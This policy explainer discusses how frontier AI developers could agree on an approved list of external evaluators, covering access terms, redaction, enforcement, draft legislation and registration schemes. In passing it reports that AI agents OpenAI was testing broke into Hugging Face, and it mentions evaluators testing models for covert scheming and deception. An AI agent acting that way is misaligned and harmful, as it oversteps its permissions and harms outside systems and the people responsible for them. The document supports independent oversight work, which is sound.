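# Industry-wide agreements among AI developers on approved external evaluators

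## How outside evaluators of AI are chosen today, and what a shared list would change

The companies that build the most capable AI models let outsiders test some of those models, often in the weeks before release. Each company picks its own evaluators and usually decides how long they have, which version of the model they may use and how much they may publish. An industry-wide agreement on approved evaluators would narrow the choice of evaluator, because developers that signed it would promise to use evaluators from one common set. Developers have so far signed looser agreements, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

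A frontier developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the state of the art. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for private auditing of these companies, counts a model as frontier if it is no more than one year behind the state of the art on a broad suite of benchmarks. An external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices.

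An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. For example, a tester might give the model a practice computer system to break into and count how often it finds a file hidden there. An audit is a check of a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. It may include evaluations, reading internal records and interviewing staff. Most outside work on AI has been evaluation. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, outsiders seldom looked at how a company governs risk, and said that auditing by their own demanding definition did not yet exist.

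Accreditation is a formal finding by a separate body that an evaluator is competent and impartial for a stated kind of work. CREST, a non-profit body for the cybersecurity trade, has accredited its first ten firms for penetration testing with AI (breaking into a client's systems, with permission, to find the weak points), according to Professional Security's *AI-enabled penetration testers accredited* (2026). Clients such as banks can still hire firms that are not accredited. An approved list restricts the buyer's choice. It is the set of evaluators whose work counts as meeting an agreement, and a developer that signs the agreement and then relies on an evaluator outside the list breaks that agreement.

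### Who the evaluators are and what they do

The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that has pushed for laws on independent verification of AI. He gave the estimate in NPR's September 2026 report *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

Governments run some of the outside evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute has been building a testing team since November 2023. NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reported that its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. That month CAISI signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and it had already renegotiated earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed so that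 its staff can test for national security risks. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member network of such bodies that published shared guidance for outside testers in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) noted that most of the private evaluators are small non-profits. METR studies how far models can act and do research on their own, SecureBio tests what models can do in biology, and Transluce looks for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research tests whether a model might covertly work against its developer's intentions. Larger commercial firms have begun to do this work too. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff of Accenture, the consulting firm, would work inside it as embedded evaluators, outsiders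 with nearly the same access as the developer's own employees.

Before a release, the developer typically gives the evaluator remote access to an early version of the model for testing. How much the evaluator can learn depends heavily on how long it has. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after the institute's first year, gives rough durations. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and writing up the results. If those results look worrying, closer testing by hand takes another week or two. Full attacks by experts, or trials of whether people do a dangerous task better with the model's help, can take several weeks.

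After release, evaluators test the public version, watch how it performs in use and build a baseline for judging later models. Anyone with an account can do some of this, and Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had no better access than an ordinary user. Evaluators also occasionally investigate accidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent a total of six days on site at OpenAI to find out why.

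None of this certifies that an AI system is safe. In its first year, the AI Security Institute thought the science was too new for that, and evaluators who spoke to NPR in 2026 were hardly more confident. One of them, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, said it was very hard to make results informative outside the test settings.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which sets out practice among the industry body's member developers, distinguishes three purposes of external assessment. In confirmation, outsiders check whether the developer ran its own tests properly and drew sound conclusions from them. In robustness work, they apply methods of their own choosing. In supplementation, they provide skills or staff that the developer lacks, which is useful to the developer but hardly a check on it. The difference matters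 for any shared list because the same organisation can do both checking and supplementation, and a press release may call both "external assessment". Goodfire, one of four organisations that OpenAI took in as embedded assessors in November 2026, will produce work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though it will also publish findings.

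### What the developer decides

The Frontier Model Forum says developers bring in outside evaluators at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The developer decides which those are. The Forum's member firms differ in their goals and methods for outside testing, few organisations can do the work, and no technical standards exist for testing frontier capabilities.

The terms are in private contracts, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is unusual in printing excerpts from some. The evaluator must submit its work to OpenAI for written approval before publishing it. OpenAI describes this review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, have published reports after going through it. But confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models,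 whatever the evaluator created or discovered by using them, and the terms of the agreement itself, so an evaluator on these terms needs permission to report a finding about an unreleased model.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares developers' safety practices, gathered data on outside access for the Winter 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. The edition came out in December and uses evidence collected up to November. Much of the information came from the companies' own survey answers.

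| Developer and model | Longest continuous access before release | Deepest technical access | Publication by evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No length given | Early versions, over a remote connection | After company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Over 2 and up to 3 weeks | Model without harmlessness training or filters | Pre-release work needs approval; tests of the released model do not |
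| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Over 3 and up to 5 weeks | Queries only, with safety filters off | Company staff rated severity and wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Over 5 weeks | Model without harmlessness training or filters | After company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | No length given | Model without harmlessness training or filters | No approval needed after release |
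| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

A model without harmlessness training answers dangerous requests too, so a tester can see what it is capable of. xAI compares well on access to such a model and on the length of testing. But neither xAI nor Google DeepMind named its evaluators, so readers cannot ask them what they did in their five weeks. The durations also describe only the best-treated evaluator at each company, and others may have had far less time.

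OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra, its new flagship model, before the public release in September 2026. SecureBio narrowed its work to fit but then got only four, according to a SecureBio statement reported by NPR. Under the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Based on the AI Security Institute's timings, four days is enough to run automated tests and little else. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, said that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice of a test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, attributed the rush to bargaining power, which he believes lies entirely with the companies.

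NPR's sources also described conflicts of interest. Accenture evaluates Anthropic and has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies, which the two firms' press releases on the evaluation work did not address. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them, that it shares a building with some of their staff, and that some of its people have close personal ties at those companies. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, thinks such ties are almost unavoidable because anyone with the skills has probably come into contact with the companies. If he is right, a list that excluded every evaluator with a connection to the industry would be very short.

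Evaluators have since gained deeper access in some cases, on the developer's terms. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that in September the company published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

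Each of the four has its own terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account. Its staff get six weeks on site, and OpenAI must approve each of them. They can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that exist only inside the company. In return, Transluce keeps editorial control, sends its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce says this is not employee-like access. Apollo Research has four months, while METR's assignment is narrower than the one it had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety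 program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI told its critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It is right that there are no standards yet, and their absence is a fair part of the case for an agreement.

### Strict and lenient evaluators look alike from outside

Suppose two developers release similar models in the same month. One gives a demanding evaluator twenty working days and a model with the safeguards off, learns of a serious flaw, postpones the release to fix it and lets the evaluator publish. The other gives a lenient evaluator four days with the public version and gets a clean report. Both can say that independent experts tested their model, which gives a hospital or an insurer little basis for choosing between them.

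Businesses already struggle to find capable testers for more ordinary AI systems because nobody has clearly defined what makes a tester qualified, according to the foundation behind Singapore's accreditation scheme for AI testing firms, announced in May 2026. One tester quoted in The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) said that many of his competitors may only run public question sets against a client's system, which he called a starting point but not enough. Regulators are also still working out what "qualified" means for evaluators of the most capable models. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), issued in June, sought experts' views on what independence and qualifications to require of these evaluators.

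The developer that chose the demanding evaluator has faced delays, extra work for its staff and bad publicity that its rival avoided. Brundage and colleagues call the result adverse selection, in which careful developers have higher costs than less careful ones that make similar claims, and buyers who cannot see the difference will not pay extra for it. They add that if only some companies accept rigorous audits, those companies may fall behind, and the public is still exposed to the weakest firms.

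This argument about incentives depends only on whether a developer could go evaluator shopping without outsiders noticing, not on whether any has. A developer goes evaluator shopping when it chooses an evaluator, or which results to publish, because it expects favourable findings. But a developer that wants to be believed also has reason to hire an evaluator known for being tough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considered OpenAI's November partners credible and pointed out that nobody had forced the company to engage them.

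A shared list would give outsiders a crude way to judge an evaluator, by whether it is on the list. Careful developers would no longer compete with rivals whose evaluators fall below the standard for admission. However, outsiders still could not distinguish strict evaluators on the list from mild ones.

### Five arrangements, from loosest to tightest

The loosest kind of agreement is a common standard for how evaluations are done, which leaves the choice of evaluator open. One example is AEF-1, the standard behind SecureBio's disclosure, published by an industry group of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum. It sets minimum operating conditions and includes questions for evaluators about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. Evaluators adopt AEF-1 but developers do not sign it, so in the Astra case it only kept OpenAI from letting a four-day test pass for a full one. SecureBio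 still did not get the other sixteen days. Developers that signed such a standard would also have to meet its minimum conditions.

An open public registry lists any evaluator that meets simple published terms. In September 2026, California's governor signed a law creating a registry of AI evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). If an agreement required developers to hire from a registry like this, they could no longer rely on testers that outsiders cannot identify. The requirement would otherwise restrict their choice very little, because a lenient evaluator can register as easily as a strict one.

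A closed approved list admits only evaluators that some body has examined and accepted. The EU's AI Act has such lists for certain products. BSI, the British standards organisation, launched an assessment for high-risk biometric systems in October 2026, but it can only help clients prepare, and cannot issue the formal certificate, until the authorities designate it a "notified body", according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. Under a closed list, a developer gives up the right to rely on an unlisted evaluator, however good, but can still look for the most lenient one on the list.

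In an assigned pool, a third party chooses the evaluator from the same kind of list. Many courts assign judges to cases by lot so that neither side can pick a sympathetic one, and an office separate from the developers could assign evaluators the same way. The developer would then have no say in who examines it, except perhaps a right to object to a conflict of interest.

The strictest arrangement would be for all developers to share a single evaluator. CAISI comes closest today, with agreements covering five developers, though each has its own agreement and they all use other evaluators too. With only one evaluator, developers would have no choice of who tested their models and could not get a second opinion that counted. Outsiders could compare results across developers, because the same people would have run the same tests on every model.

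Four of these five arrangements determine who does the evaluating, and only the common standard of work covers how it is done. Most of the complaints about OpenAI's November agreements concern how the work is done: the limits on access, the approval of staff, and the ban on publishing about internal models. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce would have a good claim to a place on any approved list, and a list by itself would have left those terms unchanged. But the arrangements can be combined, for example in a closed list that admits only evaluators that agree to refuse work below a stated minimum of time and access. A developer bound to that list could not then respond to a refusal by finding another evaluator that would accept the four days.

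## What developers would promise: the duty to use an approved evaluator

The duty to use an approved evaluator needs six clauses. They cover what triggers an evaluation, which evaluators count, what they examine, what access they get, what becomes public, and what happens if the developer breaks its promise or the evaluator finds something seriously wrong. A developer that promised only to have approved evaluators test its models could keep that promise by giving one of them two days with last year's model, leaving the report unpublished, and releasing the new model whatever the report found.

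Governments and developers have already written language for some of these clauses. No agreement that developers have signed sets up a list of approved private evaluators. A bill in the US Congress comes closest, because it would license such evaluators.

### Six texts and whom they bind

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which dates from July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code's rules on outside evaluation are in its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which covers only general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The European Commission's list of signatories, quoted in part by the website AI for Less Suffering, includes Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

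The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is one page long. The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that nobody had announced a way to enforce it.

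Officials and the companies agreed on some dates on 3 December, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). The companies are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the internal controls being audited are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. Each company will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance.

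Six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI, backed the Paris call for AI safety and security in November 2026. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing of their models, according to BetaKit, a Canadian technology outlet. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed.

Illinois has gone further and passed a law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), that requires frontier developers to have an independent outside audit every year, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

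The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, is still a bill. In September, Obernolte was hoping for a committee hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill would require a yearly outside audit of developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to retain a licensed verifier. Trahan's office said that federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, Illinois and New York.

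According to The Next Web, the five developers that have testing agreements with CAISI, the US government's testing centre, can withdraw at any time, and CAISI cannot delay or block a release.

The table compares all six texts and gives the two checks in the FRONTIER Act separate rows. A dash means the reports cited here describe no such term.

| Text | Trigger | Evaluators that count | What they examine | Access | Publication | After a breach or bad finding |
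|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Assessment of a model's systemic risks, with two exemptions | Qualified and independent; none named or approved | The model, for systemic risks | "Appropriate", without a definition | — | Commission can demand information or access, or recall a model |
| White House Accord | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; nothing tied to a release | Any independent auditor or evaluator; none named or approved | Whether controls work as intended | — | Reports go to a board committee | Company fixes the problem; no enforcement |
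| Paris call | — | Independent testers; none named in reports | The model | "Some" testing | Developers disclose capabilities, limits and risks | Company shuts down failing systems; enforcement unclear |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly | Independent third party; no approval reported | Safety protocols and legal compliance | Set in the law | Set in the law | — |
| FRONTIER Act, audit | Yearly | Competent third party without financial ties; no licence needed | Compliance with the developer's own framework | All records, staff and systems reasonably needed | Redacted report within 30 days | Fines of up to $1 million a day |
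| FRONTIER Act, verifier | At least every six months | Government-licensed organisations | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | As for the audit | As for the audit | The same fines; emergency orders if catastrophe is imminent |
| CAISI agreements | Before release, if the developer agrees | CAISI itself | National security risks | Often a model with safeguards removed | — | None |

### Which evaluators count

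The CAISI agreements name CAISI itself as the evaluator. Only the FRONTIER Act would create a way to approve private evaluators. An official in the Commerce Department would license "independent verification organizations", and a very large developer could meet its duty only by retaining one of them. This would in effect be a closed list, though the developer would still choose from it. The requirements for the yearly auditor are much looser, since the auditor must have demonstrated competence and no financial interest in the developer but doesn't need a licence. A developer could therefore still choose a lenient auditor.

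The Accord has each company work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single way of testing. The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they could use those meetings to agree on which auditors are acceptable. But auditors are due by the end of December, so most of the companies will probably choose their own before any such agreement.

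The EU Code requires external evaluators to be qualified but doesn't assign anyone to certify them. Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter obliges signatories to have suitably qualified, independent external evaluators test their models, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. The developer appoints the evaluators, and in June 2026 the Commission was still consulting on who should count as qualified. An early draft suggested one tester by name, the Commission's own AI Office, alongside "appropriate third-party evaluators", as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*.

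A signatory can skip outside evaluation if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The field has a few dozen organisations, so signatories may often be unable to appoint one, and others cannot easily check whether that is true. A public list of evaluators would help, because the Commission could ask those on it whether the developer had approached them and what it had offered. But a very short list could make the exemption apply more often.

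Illinois requires auditors to be independent, but the Transparency Coalition's account mentions no licence or register there. California is creating a register of AI auditors and standards for their work under AB 1405 and SB 813. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing law.

### When an evaluation is due

Illinois and the FRONTIER Act mainly tie audits to the calendar. A yearly audit is easy to schedule and enforce, but a developer might release several models between audits. CAISI's agreements tie testing to releases instead. That timing works for the public, but it is too late for people a model could harm while it is still inside the company. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were in testing at the time.

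The FRONTIER Act deals with this better than the other texts. Its licensed verifiers would assess the risks of a company using its models internally as well as the risks of releasing them. They would have to report within seven days if new information invalidated an earlier finding of adequate safety. The Commerce Department could also demand an extra assessment after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model. However, the bill does not require companies to wait for the verifier's report before releasing a model, so a new model could be in public use for months before the next report is due.

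Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a proposal for federal law on 30 November 2026. Under the proposal, the Greek outlet Infocom reported, risk assessments would cover internal training and use as well as release, and government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests. Amodei also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable new model to help improve future ones. Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day wait. SecureBio's voluntary standard often calls for 20 working days, or four weeks, so 14 days would be too short, while 60 days would leave time for the tests and some repairs.

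An agreement also has to say which changes to a model require a new evaluation, since developers update their models constantly. The EU Code exempts a model if its developer can show that it is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, partly by comparing their benchmark scores. This is sensible for small updates, but similar scores show only that two models are alike in what the benchmarks measure, and developers bring in outsiders partly to look for problems that the usual tests miss. A developer that relied on the exemption for one update after another could end up with a model very different from the one outsiders last examined.

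### What evaluators examine

An evaluator can ask whether a model is capable of something dangerous, whether the company's safeguards work as designed, or whether those safeguards are good enough. A favorable answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others.

The Accord's auditors are to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". A company with weak controls would pass if those controls worked as it intended. The White House's December statement described the auditor's role more broadly, as monitoring model safety, and companies may interpret the role differently from one another.

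Under the FRONTIER Act, the yearly auditor checks whether the company follows its own published safety framework, and the licensed verifier judges whether that framework is adequate, as Policy Gradients, which supports the bill, explains. Without the verifier's review, a company would have a reason to write an undemanding framework.

The bill's definition of "adequate" would be hard to apply. It requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Catastrophic risk covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Examples are help with building a weapon that is not publicly available, or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Nobody can reliably quantify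 such a risk, let alone weigh it against the benefits of a general-purpose model. Two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions, and a developer could seek out the more lenient one. Much would depend on the minimum requirements that federal regulators would have to write for the assessments.

Appendix 1.4 of the EU Code singles out four kinds of risk, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. Few evaluators are good at testing all four. For example, SecureBio would not be an obvious choice to test whether a model deceives its developer, and Apollo Research would not be an obvious choice to test what a model knows about viruses. A duty to use "an approved evaluator" is therefore too loose, and the agreement should require developers to use, for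 each risk, an evaluator approved to test that risk.

### What access they get

In September 2026 the leaders of several developers endorsed embedded evaluators. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Amodei had called for companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" to verify whether a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments. Elon Musk of xAI suggested that leading American and Chinese developers test each other's models before release. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing a common standards body. The text of the FRONTIER Act requires developers only to retain a verifier and grant it access on request, although Rubio-Licht, citing Politico, described the bill as requiring them to embed outside evaluators.

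These pledges did not specify the terms of access. Employees of an AI company differ greatly in what they may see, and an evaluator with the access of a new marketing employee would learn very little. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the AEF-1 standard, published an open letter to define the terms. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) contains five demands.

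1. Evaluators are independent of the company and keep full editorial control. No frontier developer owns or governs them, they have no other significant business with the companies they examine, and their pay does not depend on what they find.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with expertise in different risks, and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
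3. Evaluators can be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the company's board and publish their evidence, subject to limited redaction.
4. The company cannot retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings or reasonable choices of method. They need protection from lawsuits, and funding that will survive a dispute.
5. For the purposes of the evaluation, evaluators get access equal to that of the company's highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

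Evaluators should have the same access to systems, data, tools and offices as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, and should be able to talk to relevant staff one to one. For example, an evaluator should be able to read any training log that the company's own safety team can read. The EU Code's term, "appropriate" access, leaves far more room for argument. The FRONTIER Act grants whatever access is "reasonably necessary", which a developer might also dispute, but verifiers would have to describe any serious limit on their access in their reports.

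The independence requirements would exclude some current and proposed arrangements. Musk's rivals could not serve as each other's embedded evaluators. Accenture would probably not qualify as an evaluator of Anthropic, because it does other business with the company.

The letter cites AEF-1 as an example of how to turn such conditions into standard terms, and links to three early adopters. Transluce used the standard for a mental health evaluation, METR used it for a May 2026 report on frontier risk, and SecureBio included it in its published principles. Adopting the standard did not get SecureBio more than four days with Astra, because OpenAI had never agreed to it.

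Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted OpenAI's weaker terms. It may well have been right to, since refusing would have left the public with less information. But minimum conditions erode in this way when only evaluators have adopted them. If developers adopted the same conditions, an evaluator would not have to choose between keeping its standards and getting access.

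### What becomes public, and what developers may keep back

Developers have some good reasons to limit evaluators' access. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, supports outside assessments that are "rigorous, secure, and fit-for-purpose", and only "where appropriate". Every outsider with deep access is another person who could leak a model or have a laptop stolen, and a small non-profit is unlikely to have the security of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Training methods are valuable trade secrets, and a shared list would make them harder to protect because the same few evaluators would move between rival companies. Customers also have not agreed to let strangers read their conversations with a chatbot.

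Publishing some findings could also help attackers. In an article that the UK AI Security Institute summarised, Canada's AI Safety Institute argued for openness about the aims and methods of tests, but for withholding sensitive material on weapons and cyberattacks and details of how to get round a model's safeguards. Publishing test questions can also make them less useful, because developers may train later models on the answers.

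These reasons justify withholding particular details, but not a right to approve the whole report, like the one OpenAI's contracts have given it over work on unreleased models. The Evaluator Forum would replace approval with a "time-limited redaction process". The company could ask for cuts only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. The time limit would prevent a company from burying an embarrassing report by taking six months to review it.

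The phrase limits how long the process can take but does not clearly set an end date for the redactions themselves. An agreement should probably do both. A method for defeating a model's safeguards is often much less dangerous once the developer has fixed the weakness or withdrawn the model, whereas a recipe for a weapon stays dangerous. Redactions could therefore lapse after a year unless the developer shows that the reason for them still holds.

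The letter also does not specify who would settle a dispute if the evaluator thinks a cut is unjustified. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the government would see it before the developer had removed anything. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, describing each redaction and giving the reason for it. Federal or participating state officials who thought a redaction was too broad could ask the Commerce Department to review it, and the department would have 30 days to decide. A private agreement would need someone else to review disputed cuts, such as a retired judge with security clearance.

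One of the bill's grounds for redaction is questionable because it covers a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", which are often what the verifier has examined. If read broadly, it would let a company black out most of a report on why its safeguards had failed. The Evaluator Forum's grounds, security and public safety, would still protect details that an attacker could use.

The hardest case for embedded evaluators is a model that the company never releases. Transluce accepted OpenAI's ban on publishing about such models. The ban keeps commercial plans secret, but it also stops evaluators from publishing about systems that outsiders have no other way of learning about. A fair compromise would let the evaluator publish the risk and its severity without describing the model.

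### What follows a breach or a bad finding

A developer breaks the agreement if it uses an unlisted evaluator, refuses the promised access or suppresses a report. The agreement needs one response to these breaches and another for when a developer follows all the rules but learns that its model is dangerous.

The FRONTIER Act provides fines of up to $1 million for each day a breach continues. The EU Code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is law, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, or order recalls. The Accord and the Paris call have no comparable penalties. Amodei welcomed the Accord, but he argued in his November proposal that a single company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to put the public at risk.

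Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a technology policy non-profit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools she wanted included a duty to fix faults and ways to tell outsiders about failed checks.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier in writing what it had done or planned to do about each recommendation, and the verifier would have seven more days to judge whether that was enough. Both sides' conclusions would then go to the Commerce Department. If the verifier found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

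The bill provides few measures between a written reply and an emergency order. It fines a developer for failing to reply, but leaves regulators to decide when the developer must carry out a recommendation. Fathom (2026), which strongly supports the bill, asked Congress for more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Amodei's proposal would add an intermediate measure by letting the government block training or deployment when a model's capabilities passed set limits and its safeguards had not kept up.

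A private agreement could give the evaluator a veto over release, but this seems premature. Evaluators are unsure how well their tests predict behaviour in real use, and a mistaken veto could keep a useful model off the market for months. The agreement could also leave the developer free to read the report and do as it likes, which is close to what happens now. A third option is to let the developer release a model over the evaluator's objection, but only if the developer's independent board committee makes the decision and publishes its reasons first. Directors who had to sign such a statement would probably read the report carefully. When the danger is severe and imminent, the developer should have to stop and tell the government.

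### A model duty

The four risks in the duty below come from the EU Code, the rules on access and redaction come mostly from the Evaluator Forum, and most of the deadlines come from the FRONTIER Act. The rules for expired redactions and for release despite an objection are new.

1. The developer will have approved evaluators examine each new frontier model, and each substantial change to one, before release and before wide use inside the company. They will also examine its safety practices every six months and after any serious incident.
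2. Only evaluators on the approved list for the risk in question count. They may have no financial stake in the developer, no other significant business with it, and no payment that depends on their findings. If no listed evaluator is available, the developer will publish the names of those it asked and the terms it offered.
3. The evaluators will cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They will report what the model can do, whether the safeguards work, and whether those safeguards are good enough.
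4. For at least 20 working days, the evaluators will have the same access as the developer's own senior risk staff, including to a version of the model without safeguards. The developer may require them to work on its premises and may withhold customers' data. The evaluators will report any other refusal.
5. The evaluators will write and publish their own reports. The developer has 30 days to request cuts that protect trade secrets, customers, privacy, security or public safety, and must give a public reason for each. An independent reviewer will settle disputes. Cuts lapse after a year unless the reviewer renews them. The developer's board will receive the full report at once.
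6. The developer will answer every recommendation in writing within 14 days, and the evaluators will publish their opinion of the answer. It may release a model over their objection only if its independent board committee first publishes its reasons. If the evaluators find an imminent risk of catastrophe, the developer will stop using the model and inform the government within 72 hours. If the developer breaks any of these clauses, the body that keeps the list will announce it, and the developer may not claim to meet the agreement until it has put the matter right.

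## How evaluators get onto the list and off it

If an approved list includes weak evaluators, a developer can keep its promise to use a listed evaluator and still learn little about its model. Whoever maintains the list therefore has to examine evaluators before admitting them and keep examining them afterwards. Two California laws, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, contain parts of such a procedure. Approval schemes for testing laboratories in other industries contain most of the rest.

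### The application

AB 1405, one of the California laws, shows how little an application can involve. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. The law apparently would not cover tests of a model's abilities done for other purposes.

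To register, an auditor sends the state's Government Operations Agency its contact details, the laws it audits under, any certifications it holds and a description of at most 500 words. It also sends its standard operating procedure, with the basis for any claims about how accurate its methods are. The agency publishes this information and gives the auditor a number. The law does not require anyone to check beforehand that the methods work, and the register must carry a notice that the state does not endorse the auditors on it. Registered auditors must put suitably skilled people on each audit, but the agency would probably learn of a failure to do this only after somebody complained.

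As enacted, SB 813 goes further by giving the same agency until January 2028 to write rules for designating "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants will have to submit evidence of their competence, the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and any documents the agency needs to check their claims. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has sufficiently expert staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of control by the companies it assesses. Designation could therefore become a real test of quality, but the law lets the agency decide how high to set the standard and does not require developers to hire a designated organisation.

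The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected that a late draft of SB 813 required no minimum experience, record of similar work, formal accreditation or independently validated methods. It read the draft correctly, and the enacted law doesn't require these either. The group opposed the whole scheme as premature and preferred to have companies assess their own risks.

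An application to a frontier list should name the people who will do the work, because in an organisation of fifteen, only two may have the necessary skills. It should also state which risks the applicant wants approval to test and provide past reports, preferably including one that a client disliked.

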